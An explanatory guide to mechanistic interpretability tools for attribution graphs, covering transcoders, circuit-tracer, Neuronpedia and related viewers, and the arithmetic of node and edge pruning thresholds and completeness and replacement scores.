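# Interactive Tools for Exploring Circuit Graphs in Neural Networks

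## What an attribution graph is and why it needs an interface

An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps a language model took from one prompt to one piece of output. Its nodes represent things that were active inside the model while it processed the prompt, and its edges show how strongly each one raised or lowered the activity of others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the internal workings of neural networks in understandable terms, use these graphs to form hypotheses, such as that a model completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" arrives internally at Texas before it outputs "Austin", instead of retrieving a memorized answer in one step.

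Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the method in its present form in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure and tests it mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. Anthropic also released an interactive viewer for the graphs. Later public tools that build on this work include the programming library circuit-tracer and the circuit-tracing interface on Neuronpedia, an older website for exploring model features.

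### Features and transcoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token position has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which the model's layers add to in sequence. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately and consists of many simple units called neurons.

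Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, which makes them poor nodes for a diagram. The usual explanation is that a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Interpretability researchers therefore train a second network to supply better units, called features. A feature is active on few inputs and often matches a concept a person can name. Some features respond to a particular word, such as "digital". Others promote a particular output, and Ameisen and colleagues give these labels such as "say DAG". Features for more abstract ideas tend to be in the middle layers. Some matches are imperfect. For example, one feature that the same team filed under "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

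The older way to obtain features was the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce a model's activations at one point. Its features show what the model represents there, but tracing how one feature produces another is difficult. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that such a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. Tracing through the MLP therefore either gives an intractably large circuit or fails to separate what holds on one input from what holds in general. The paper instead uses transcoders, which are wider, sparsely active networks that learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Researchers can then trace from feature to feature without passing through the neurons.

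Each feature in a transcoder has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The transcoder takes the dot product of the MLP's input and the encoder vector, then adds a constant to get the pre-activation. If the pre-activation exceeds a threshold, it becomes the feature's activation; otherwise the activation is zero. An active feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by the activation, to the predicted output. Training rewards accurate prediction and penalizes having many features active at once.

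Anthropic's papers use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature contributes to the output of its own layer's MLP and of every later one. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary per-layer transcoders contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, because each layer had its own copy. The cross-layer version collapsed them all into features at layer 1. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model does pass the concept along layer by layer, the simpler graph no longer shows it.

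### The replacement model

The graph describes a replacement model, in which transcoders take the place of all the MLP layers. When run on its own, the replacement model only roughly matches the original. The largest one that Anthropic built for its 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded tokens the original could easily predict.

To study one prompt, researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model, which is exact only for that prompt. They run the original model, measure the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction, and add that difference back in as a constant. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run. These patterns are the weights that determine how much each position draws from every earlier one. The numbers by which the model rescales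 its activations between layers stay fixed too.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the circuit-tracer library, explains that detaching these components removes both the attention and normalization nonlinearities. Only multiplication and addition remain between one feature and the next, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much one contributed to the other. However, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it, and no viewer can supply that explanation. An exact match between the outputs of the local replacement model and the original model also doesn't prove that both computed the output the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

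### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node:

- A feature node is one active feature at one token position. If the same feature is active on three tokens, it appears three times.
- A token node stands for one token of the prompt, as the model first encodes it.
- An error node holds the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and there is nothing in it to read.
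- An output node stands for a candidate next token. The circuit-tracer library, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, introduced, includes by default the ten likeliest candidates, or fewer if a smaller number already covers 95% of the probability.

An edge runs from a source node *s* to a target node *t*, and its weight is the source's activation multiplied by a linear weight:

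$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the target's pre-activation changes per unit of source activation, counting every direct route through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. This excludes routes through other features, because those have their own edges. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula for a model that takes images as well as text.

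Everything between the nodes is linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. For example, if only three nodes fed a "say Austin" feature at the end of the Dallas prompt, and the encoder's constant were zero, the feature's pre-activation would be the sum of those three edge weights.

| Source node | Activation | Linear weight | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
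| "say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error node | 1 (fixed) | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The edges sum to 2.0 + 1.2 − 0.7 = 2.5. This is above the threshold of 1, so the feature is active at 2.5. Without the "Texas" feature, the sum drops to 0.5, below the threshold, so the graph predicts that "say Austin" would switch off. The absolute values of the edges sum to 3.9, and the error node supplies 0.7 of that, so about 18% of the input to this feature comes from a source that nobody can interpret. The edges add up exactly to the pre-activation only in the full graph, before the software removes weak edges.

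### How large the graphs are

Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active features per token position. The average was 88 for the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model and 235 for the largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. At a hundred per position, a twenty-token prompt has about 2,000 feature nodes. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones and never backward through the text, which rules out roughly three quarters of the four million ordered pairs of nodes and leaves about a million possible edges. Doubling the length of the prompt quadruples that number. Ameisen and colleagues write that edges can run into the millions even for short prompts.

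Graphs of this size are hard for computers to process as well as for people to read. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* computed incoming edges for only the 7,500 most influential features of each prompt, partly because larger graphs fit poorly in memory.

Software then prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and edges that contribute most to the output. Anthropic's default settings typically leave about 10 times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges, though the ratios depend on prompt length. A pruned graph still often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. At that ratio, the raw graph would have had at least five million edges, so the largest graphs probably come from longer prompts. Short prompts can produce much smaller graphs, such as the 55-node graph for an acronym prompt in the same paper, also pruned at the default setting.

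Other groups report sizes in the same range. The pruned graphs in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) range from about 80 to about 585 nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generation model. Its graphs for image targets started with an average of 1.8 million edges. After merging positions and pruning, they had an average of 337 nodes and about 20,700 edges. This reduction of about 88 times is well short of Anthropic's 500, and the model is of a different kind, but the finished graphs are about the same size.

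Earlier circuit research rarely faced this problem because its nodes were usually whole components of the model, especially attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. The project page for *Sparse Feature Circuits* cites a well-known example from 2023, in which Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how the small model GPT-2 picks the indirect object of a sentence to a subset of the model's components. A diagram of a few dozen attention heads fits in one static figure that a reader can understand without software. Hanna, co-first author of the circuit-tracer paper with Mateusz Piotrowski, writes in a fellowship proposal that the weakness of such diagrams is that they show which components perform a task without explaining what each one means. Feature nodes are meant to supply the meaning, but there are far more of them.

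A component circuit usually describes a task, so one figure can serve for many inputs, whereas an attribution graph describes a single prompt. In an August 2025 review published on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call these graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds in general. Each new prompt produces a new graph of several hundred nodes, and no one has yet drawn a figure for it.

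### What the interface has to do

Lindsey and colleagues write that the raw data of attribution graphs "is not particularly useful on its own", and they count their interface among their most important contributions. They are not neutral, since they built it, but the numbers support their view.

The software has to prune the graph before anyone can read it, and the researcher needs control over how much it removes, because pruning makes the graph easier to read but loses detail. Even a pruned graph of 300 nodes and 20,000 edges has more than 60 incoming edges per node on average, too many to read if they are all drawn at once. A usable viewer shows the edges of one node at a time and lets the researcher move from there to the next node. In circuit-tracer's interface, clicking a node shows the nodes that contribute most to it and the nodes it contributes most to.

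A feature node also has no name at first, only coordinates such as feature 3829 in layer 8 at position 3. To find out what it stands for, a researcher has to look at the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes. At a minute per node, 300 nodes would take five hours. Lindsey and colleagues report that on prompts where the method works, a practiced user can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. That is too little time to study every node, so the viewer has to show the evidence for a feature when the researcher asks for it and hide it otherwise.

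Each click on a node replaces the previous view, so a researcher has to remember what came before. One aim of Ameisen and colleagues' design is to let researchers revisit nodes and paths. In circuit-tracer, a researcher can pin nodes, and a separate pane shows only those nodes and the edges between them. The page's URL stores the selection, so a colleague who opens the link sees the same circuit.

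Many of the pinned nodes play the same role. In a prompt that asks the model to complete the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features feed the same later nodes. Researchers merge such features into a supernode. The viewer has to let them do this by hand, because Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed.

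At that point the researcher has a hypothesis about the replacement model, and the original model may work differently. To test the hypothesis, the researcher changes the value of a feature or supernode in the original model and checks whether the rest of the network responds as the graph predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "Texas" features weakened and the "say a capital" features stayed largely the same. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". If an interface can send a supernode directly to such an experiment, the researcher doesn't have to copy dozens of feature coordinates by hand.

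## Choosing a tool

Several later tools reuse Anthropic's viewer for attribution graphs, so they look much alike. They differ in which models they can trace, whether they run on the researcher's own computer, and how much code it takes to test a hypothesis. For most researchers, the main constraint on the choice is which models a tool can trace. A tool needs units to use as nodes, and for most tools this means someone must already have trained transcoders for every MLP layer of the model. Only a few families of open models have a full set.

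### Anthropic's viewer

The viewer divides the screen into four panes. One shows the whole pruned graph, with the prompt at the bottom and the output at the top. A second lists the selected node's strongest connections. The third, the feature dashboard, shows a feature's example texts, the output tokens it promotes and suppresses most, and summary statistics, and has a field for typing a label. The fourth, the subgraph view, shows pinned nodes and supernodes.

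Ameisen and colleagues shared the code for this interface to help others replicate their work. The code only displays graphs, so other software has to compute them and write them to files the viewer can read. The viewer can't run a language model, so it can't steer one. On its own, it mainly suits programmers who already have graphs and want to show them on their own page.

Anthropic's researchers can do more with the interface than outsiders can, because they have access to the models behind it. Anthropic hasn't released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku or the 18-layer research model, so outsiders can open its Haiku graphs on Neuronpedia but can't make new ones. Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and its largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million. The largest public one for Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, has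 2.5 million. Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model matched the original more often as they added features, so researchers who use the smaller public transcoders should probably expect more of the computation to end up in error nodes.

### The circuit-tracer library

Anthropic released circuit-tracer in May 2025 so that other researchers could make their own graphs. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Hanna and Piotrowski wrote the library as part of the company's fellowship program, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. The library computes the graph for a prompt, displays it in Anthropic's viewer and lets the researcher change feature values in the running model.

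Earlier open-source code supported only parts of circuit analysis. Hanna and colleagues identified one library, feature-circuits, that could find, display and intervene on a circuit, but it had no interactive way to label the circuit or look at its features. Earlier methods also required a researcher to build a dataset and choose a measure of the model's performance on it, whereas circuit-tracer requires only one prompt.

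The quickest way to use the library is to run a single command in a terminal, giving it a prompt, the name of a transcoder set and an output folder. The library then computes and prunes the graph, writes the files for the viewer and starts a small web server on the same machine. The user opens the graph in a browser. If the library is running on a rented or university server, the user also has to forward a network port to their own computer.

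Researchers who run the same steps from Python have more control. They can save the raw graph to a file and analyze it without the viewer. They can also change what the graph explains by tracing back from the difference between two tokens instead of from the most likely next tokens. This helps explain, for example, why the model preferred "Austin" to "Dallas", because anything that raises both answers equally cancels out.

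Steering also requires writing code when the library runs locally. The researcher gives each feature's layer, position and index along with its new value, and the library returns the model's new output and the new activations of the other features. A script can read the layer, position and index from the viewer's URL. The library can also keep a change in place while the model writes many tokens. In one of Hanna and colleagues' examples, suppressing the Spanish features at every position made Gemma-2 2B continue a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in English.

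#### Which models it can trace

The documentation for version 0.5.0 lists these transcoder sets:

| Model family | Sizes | Type of transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (Google) | 2B | Per-layer, and two cross-layer sets (426,000 and 2.5 million features) |
| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 20B | Cross-layer |
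| Gemma 3 (Google) | 270M to 27B | Per-layer |

In their 2025 paper, Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas the largest model in earlier open-source work had 2 billion. The list of supported models now goes up to 27 billion. However, cross-layer transcoders, which give shorter graphs, are available for only three models, two of them very small.

The Gemma 3 models also need a different backend, the software that runs the model and reads its activations. The default backend, TransformerLens, is faster and uses less memory, but it works only with model designs its developers have added. The alternative, NNsight, works with most models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. Hanna and colleagues still call it experimental and warn that it may lack some of the default version's functions.

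Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, report that version 0.3.1 of the library lets users trace any Hugging Face Transformers model through NNsight after writing a short mapping for it. The model still needs transcoders. In April 2026, Hanna added support for Top-K transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the most active features, so that the library could load a set trained by researchers at Meta.

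#### What hardware it needs

The library is designed for models that fit on a single GPU, and Hanna and colleagues (2025) rule out using the graphics chips in Apple computers. They recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they explain, so by default the library keeps the decoder vectors on disk and loads them only when needed. Users without a GPU can run Gemma-2 2B for free on Google Colab, a service that runs Python notebooks on Google's machines. The free version has too little memory for the other models.

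The 40 GB figure dates from before the library could trace the largest Gemma 3 models. In the usual 16-bit format, the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model alone take up 54 GB, so tracing it on one GPU requires a data-center card.

#### What to do if a model has no transcoders

Circuit-tracer doesn't train transcoders, so a researcher whose model isn't on the list has to train them with other software first. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma-2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU. One with 5 million features for Gemma-2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. Most academic groups could manage the smaller run, but the larger one would occupy a single GPU for more than five months.

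Per-layer transcoders take less compute to train than cross-layer transcoders of the same size because each feature writes to only one layer. But Ameisen and colleagues found that with equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders did as well or better, since they needed fewer features to reach the same quality. EleutherAI, an open research group, has published a training library for people with limited GPU memory. After training, the researcher still has to collect the texts that activate each feature most and upload them in Neuronpedia's format so that the feature dashboard has examples to show.

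#### Which version to install

The library's documentation suggests installing it from PyPI, but the 0.5.0 package on PyPI comes from a copy of the code that an account named Caerii maintains. The project's citation links to a different repository, which belongs to Decode Research, the organization that runs Neuronpedia. The two versions may be nearly identical, but a researcher who wants the maintainers' own code should install it from Decode Research's repository and record the exact version so that others can reproduce the graphs.

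### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia runs circuit-tracer on its own servers, so users need only a browser. A user types a prompt, clicks a button and gets a graph a few seconds later. Lin (2025), who leads the Neuronpedia project at Decode Research, reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had made almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June 2025, about two weeks after the release.

The hosted version has two advantages over the local one. Features often have labels written by a language model, so newcomers see short phrases as well as coordinates. Users can also save graphs and subgraphs on the site and share them by link.

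At first, Neuronpedia could trace only Gemma-2 2B. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced a second model, Qwen3-4B, and steering from the graph page. Users can now suppress a pinned node or supernode and read the model's new answer on the same screen. They can also search for a feature that isn't in the graph and add it to the experiment. Steering worked only for Gemma-2 2B until November 2025, when Neuronpedia extended it to Qwen3-4B.

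Neuronpedia announced in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* (2025) that the same update added a "Remix" button, which reopens the prompt behind a graph so that the user can edit it and make a new one. For Gemma-2 2B, the user can also switch between Google DeepMind's per-layer transcoders and the cross-layer set from Anthropic's fellows. Comparing the two graphs is an easy way to check a finding. Each set divides the model's activity into features differently, so a step that appears in only one graph may come from the transcoders rather than the model. The page also shows two scores for how much of a graph depends on error nodes.

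Since January 2026, Neuronpedia has also traced Gemma 3 models, and in April it added a graph for Qwen3-1.7B that includes attention units. Ordinary graphs treat attention patterns as fixed and don't explain them, so the research group OpenMOSS added sparse units for attention alongside the transcoders. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the display, in which attention units appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles. When a user selects a triangle, the page lists the features that contributed most to the model's attending from one position to another. This is the only graph described here that helps explain why a model moved information between tokens, and it exists for only this one small model.

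Neuronpedia limits prompt length. In August 2025, the maximum for Qwen3-4B was 64 tokens, about a long sentence or two. According to *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026), Neuronpedia now runs its circuit tracing and other services on its own faster software, which allows it to raise token limits and host larger models. The post doesn't give a new limit for graphs, so a user with a long prompt should test it on the site before planning a study around it.

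Neuronpedia is also useful to researchers who make their graphs elsewhere, because they can upload them, including graphs of models that the site doesn't run. The site checks each file against a published format based on Anthropic's. Users can then pin the graph's nodes, read its feature details and share it, as with any other graph on the site. Researchers at the company Goodfire have uploaded a graph of GPT-2 Small.

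Neuronpedia's menu lists the circuit tracer as last updated in April 2026. Since then, posts on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, have mostly covered other methods, including a viewer for attention heads and a technique that describes a model's internal activity in sentences. The circuit tracer still works, but it may not get frequent additions.

### Tools that use neurons or their own displays

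ADAG, a library from the research lab Transluce, works around the shortage of transcoders by building graphs from the model's own MLP neurons, which requires no extra training. It supports Llama and Qwen models and displays the graphs in an adapted version of circuit-tracer's interface. It can also be used to steer the model, and it automatically groups neurons and describes each group.

ADAG's usefulness depends on how readable neurons are. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues dispute part of the usual case for transcoders, reporting that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. Arora and Wu also maintain ADAG, so they have an interest in the result. But Anthropic's researchers, who prefer transcoders, wrote in 2025 that they expected graphs of raw neurons to yield plenty of insights. They also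 found that a neuron's strongest activations are the easiest to interpret. Sparsity makes a graph smaller, but a person may still be unable to name each node, so ADAG users should check whether the neurons in their own graph make sense.

CLT-Forge, a 2026 library for using cross-layer transcoders on a larger scale, computes graphs with circuit-tracer and displays them in its own interface. The interface is built with Dash, a Python framework for web dashboards, so researchers who know Python can change it without learning JavaScript. Two other viewers from 2026 are CircuitKIT, which has graph, comparison and dashboard modes, and an HTML visualizer that accompanies a February paper on finding prompt-specific circuits.

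Some volunteers have built smaller tools on top of Neuronpedia. Michael J. Kenney's Circuit-Motifs loads any graph in Neuronpedia's format and looks for network motifs, small wiring patterns that biologists use to compare networks such as those of genes. Melissa Wessel's NP-Feature-Compare shows the dashboards of two features side by side. Neuronpedia also runs the Interpretability Explorer, a public list of tools that accepts submissions from anyone. Readers can look for newer tools in its circuit tracing section.

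Meta's LM Transparency Tool, from 2024, is a forerunner of all of these. It traces a prediction back through the model's layers and shows the paths from input to output that mattered most. The user can then break down a layer's contribution into individual attention heads and neurons. It has no transcoder features, so the user has to work out what each head or neuron does. Anthropic's later viewer also traces predictions backward, but it adds units that are easier to name.

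### Which tool to use

The table compares the four tools that a researcher is most likely to choose between.

| Tool | Models | Requirements | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's viewer | Any, if the graph files already exist | Some web programming | No |
| circuit-tracer | Those with transcoders, from 270M to 27B parameters | Python or a terminal, and a GPU with at least 15 GB (free on Colab for Gemma-2 2B) | Yes, in Python |
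| Neuronpedia | Gemma-2 2B, Gemma 3, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B with attention nodes, and uploaded graphs | A browser | Yes, on the graph page for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3-4B |
| ADAG | Llama and Qwen families, through their neurons | Python | Yes, within its pipeline |

For users who don't want to write code, Neuronpedia is the clear choice, and Gemma-2 2B is the best model to start with. For that model, the site offers two types of transcoder to compare, steering on the page, and worked examples such as the Dallas prompt. A user who finds a plausible circuit should generate the graph again with the other transcoder set before trusting the circuit.

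**Local research on an open model.** If the model has transcoders, circuit-tracer is the tool to use. Gemma-2 2B requires the least compute for developing a method. Qwen3 is better for checking whether a finding holds in larger models, because it has the same type of transcoder at five model sizes. Uploading the finished graphs to Neuronpedia gives colleagues a link they can open without installing anything. For a Llama or Qwen model without transcoders, trying ADAG takes far less effort than training a new set.

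The tools are weakest at comparing several circuits. Hanna and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody yet knew how to combine the circuits from many prompts into one account of how a model performs a task. A researcher can still make comparison easier by using the same model, transcoder set and pruning settings for every graph. Feature 3829 in layer 8 is then the same feature in every graph, whereas feature numbers from different transcoder sets are unrelated.

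The best tool depends on how many graphs the researcher is comparing. For two or three, Remix and two browser windows are enough, and NP-Feature-Compare helps when two features look alike. For dozens of prompts on one task, ADAG is a better fit because it traces neurons across a whole dataset and groups them by how they behave on it. Circuit-Motifs can compare graphs that have no features in common, such as graphs of two different models, but it compares only their structure, so the researcher still has to work out what the nodes mean.

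## Setting the pruning thresholds

After a tool computes an attribution graph, the researcher chooses how much of it to display by setting two thresholds between 0 and 1, one for nodes and one for edges. A higher threshold keeps more of the graph. In circuit-tracer, the library by Hanna and colleagues, the defaults are 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, the same settings Ameisen and colleagues used. Changing the thresholds does not affect the model or any edge weight, but a researcher who prunes an important node may misread the nodes that remain.

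### How the software ranks nodes

The software keeps the nodes with the most influence, meaning the largest total effect on the output over all paths. Ranking by direct edges to the output would be simpler, but many features in early and middle layers act mainly through other features. The calculation has four steps:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value, so that an edge that suppresses a feature counts as much as one that excites it.
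2. Divide each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that its inputs add up to 1. This gives a matrix $A$, whose entry $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$.
3. Add up the paths of every length. The matrix $A$ holds paths of one step, $A^2$ holds paths of two steps, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it.
4. Take the rows of the result that belong to the output nodes and average them, weighting each candidate token by its probability. Each node now has one number, its influence.

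In symbols, the third step is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Edges never run in a circle, so the series stops after a finite number of terms, and a computer can get the whole sum from one matrix inversion.

One example small enough to work by hand is a graph with one token node E, one error node R, three features F1 to F3, and one output L with probability 1.

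| Target | Incoming edges | Shares after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | E 1 | E 1.00 |
| F2 | E 3, R 1 | E 0.75, R 0.25 |
| F3 | F1 +3, F2 −2 | F1 0.60, F2 0.40 |
| L | F3 6, F2 3, F1 1 | F3 0.60, F2 0.30, F1 0.10 |

F3 affects the output only directly, so its influence is 0.60. F2 has 0.30 directly and 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 through F3, for a total of 0.54. F1 has 0.10 directly and 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 through F3, for a total of 0.46. The token E supplies all of F1's input and three quarters of F2's, so its influence is 0.46 + 0.75 × 0.54 = 0.865. The error node supplies the remaining quarter of F2's input, so its influence is 0.25 × 0.54 = 0.135.

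These numbers add up to 2.6 instead of 1 because the calculation counts each path once at every node it passes through. The total is also the average number of steps in a path from the output back to E or R. So "80% of the influence" doesn't mean 80% of the model's behavior on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues offer the percentage reading only "very roughly speaking".

Influence has no sign, so the ranking doesn't show that F2 gets 0.24 of its influence from an edge that suppresses F3. Ameisen and colleagues mention an alternative first step that sets negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values. In the example, F1 would then supply all of F3's input, raising F1's influence to 0.70 and cutting F2's to 0.30. Step 2 also removes absolute size, so inputs of +30 and −20 get the same shares as inputs of +3 and −2.

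To check the influence measure, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature, one at a time, on 20 prompts and recorded how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the change better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. Across pairs of features, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first on the activation of the second. These results are good evidence for ranking by influence, though there may be exceptions on any single prompt.

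Step 4 of the paper's pseudocode contains an error. The rows of $B$ represent targets, so the influences on the output are in the output's row. The pseudocode multiplies $B$ by the output weights from the right instead of the left, which gives every node an influence of zero if implemented literally. The description in the paper's main text is correct.

### Which nodes stay on screen

The software sorts the nodes by influence and adds up their shares of the total.

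| Node | Influence | Share of total | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.865 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| F3 | 0.600 | 0.231 | 0.563 |
| F2 | 0.540 | 0.208 | 0.771 |
| F1 | 0.460 | 0.177 | 0.948 |
| R | 0.135 | 0.052 | 1.000 |

Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode keeps a node if the cumulative share up to and including that node is at most the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it keeps E, F3 and F2 and removes F1 and R. The output stays because the graph exists to explain it.

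A researcher who clicks on F3 now sees an active feature whose only input is −2. In the full graph, F3 receives +3 from F1 and −2 from F2, and the total of +1 explains why it is active. Pruning removed F1, but a threshold of 0.95 keeps it. F1 was the only excitatory input to the strongest feature in the graph, yet it ranked fourth in influence, because influence measures how much of the path weight runs through a node, not whether another node would be active without it.

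#### Two versions of the rule

Users of circuit-tracer might never see this problem, because other descriptions of the procedure keep enough nodes to reach the threshold. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which used the library, describes taking the minimum number of top nodes whose influence sums to 80% of the total. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also selects the smallest set of features that reaches the threshold. In the example, E, F3 and F2 reach only 77.1%, so under this rule a threshold of 0.8 also keeps F1. The first four nodes reach only 94.8%, so a threshold of 0.95 also keeps the error node.

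The documentation for circuit-tracer 0.5.0 is less clear, describing the node threshold as "keep nodes with cumulative influence >= threshold". Taken literally, this would keep the least influential nodes, so it presumably means the smallest set that reaches the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode uses the "up to" rule for nodes and the "reaches" rule for edges.

The two rules differ by one node unless several are tied. The node at the boundary rarely matters in a graph of 200 nodes, but in a graph of 30 it can be a step in the mechanism. Readers who need the exact behavior can find it in the pruning function in their installed version's `graph.py`.

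#### Pruning the edges

The software prunes edges after nodes. It recomputes the shares and influences on the smaller graph, then scores each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence. If the target is an output node, it uses the token's probability instead of influence. It keeps the highest-scoring edges until their combined score reaches the edge threshold.

With the node threshold at 0.95, the example has seven edges left, and their scores again add up to 2.6. The weakest is F1's direct edge to the output, at 0.1. The other six make up 96.2% of the total, so an edge threshold of 0.98 keeps all seven and a threshold of 0.95 drops F1's direct edge. The sample code in the paper by Hanna and colleagues sets the edge threshold to 0.95, but the command-line tool defaults to 0.98. Two people who trace the same prompt can therefore see different edges without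 meaning to, if one copies the sample code and the other uses the command-line default.

Recomputing the shares also makes the earlier mistake look more certain. With F1 removed, F2 supplies all of F3's remaining input, so the software scores the inhibitory edge as if it were F3's only input.

Even an edge threshold of 0.98 removes many edges. Pruning typically reduces the number of edges 500-fold. If edges were spread evenly, removing nine in ten nodes would reduce the number about 100-fold, so the edge threshold would account for the remaining factor of five.

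circuit-tracer prunes the graph when it writes the files for the viewer. The viewer has its own filter, but it can only hide what is already in those files. A researcher who suspects a node is missing therefore has to write the files again with a higher threshold. This is quick if they saved the raw graph, because they don't have to repeat the slow step of computing the edges.

### How much of the computation a pruned graph covers

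Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph rests on error nodes, and Neuronpedia shows both. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which compares ways of training transcoders, gives compact definitions:

- The completeness score is local. For each node, it takes the fraction of the input that comes from anything other than error nodes, then averages these fractions, weighting each node by its influence on the output.
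- The replacement score is global. It is the fraction of the influence from the input to the output that travels only through nodes that aren't errors.

In the unpruned example, the replacement score is E's influence, 0.865, because the rest of the influence traced back from the output ends at R. The completeness score is a weighted average, and only F2 has an error among its inputs. If the output node has weight 1, the score is (2.6 − 0.135) / 2.6, or about 0.95.

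Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph by counting the removed nodes as errors. In the example at 0.8, under the "up to" rule, F1 becomes an error, so the output loses 10% of its input, F3 loses 60% and F2 still lacks 25%. The completeness score falls from 0.95 to 0.72. The replacement score falls further, from 0.865 to 0.405, because the only remaining route from the token to the output runs through F2. So a graph that keeps 77% of the influence can keep fewer than half of the complete paths.

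The replacement score also separates types of transcoder more clearly than the completeness score does. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and the per-layer graph 0.78. The replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. *Cross-Layer TopK* compared four transcoder training methods on 100 prompts and also found a wider gap on the replacement score. With the same budget of 360 active features per token, a method that shares the budget across all layers scored higher than one that gives each layer its own allowance, by 0.04 on the replacement score and 0.008 on the completeness score.

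A replacement score can also rise because more features are active. In that comparison, one transcoder type ranked second on the score although it reproduced the MLP outputs worst of the four. It had 452 active features per token instead of 360, so influence had more features to flow through. Scores from transcoder sets with different numbers of active features are therefore hard to compare, and the graph with the higher score may take longer to read.

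On Neuronpedia, a researcher can also see the scores for a selection of nodes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* defines these scores to count only the features the researcher has grouped, so everything else lowers the score. A low score for a selection doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is bad. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't score their simplified diagrams, because these leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as those indicating that a prompt is a math problem.

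### One prompt at four thresholds

Ameisen and colleagues published one graph at four node thresholds. The graph is for a prompt where the model has to finish the acronym of the fictional "International Advanced Security Group".

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |
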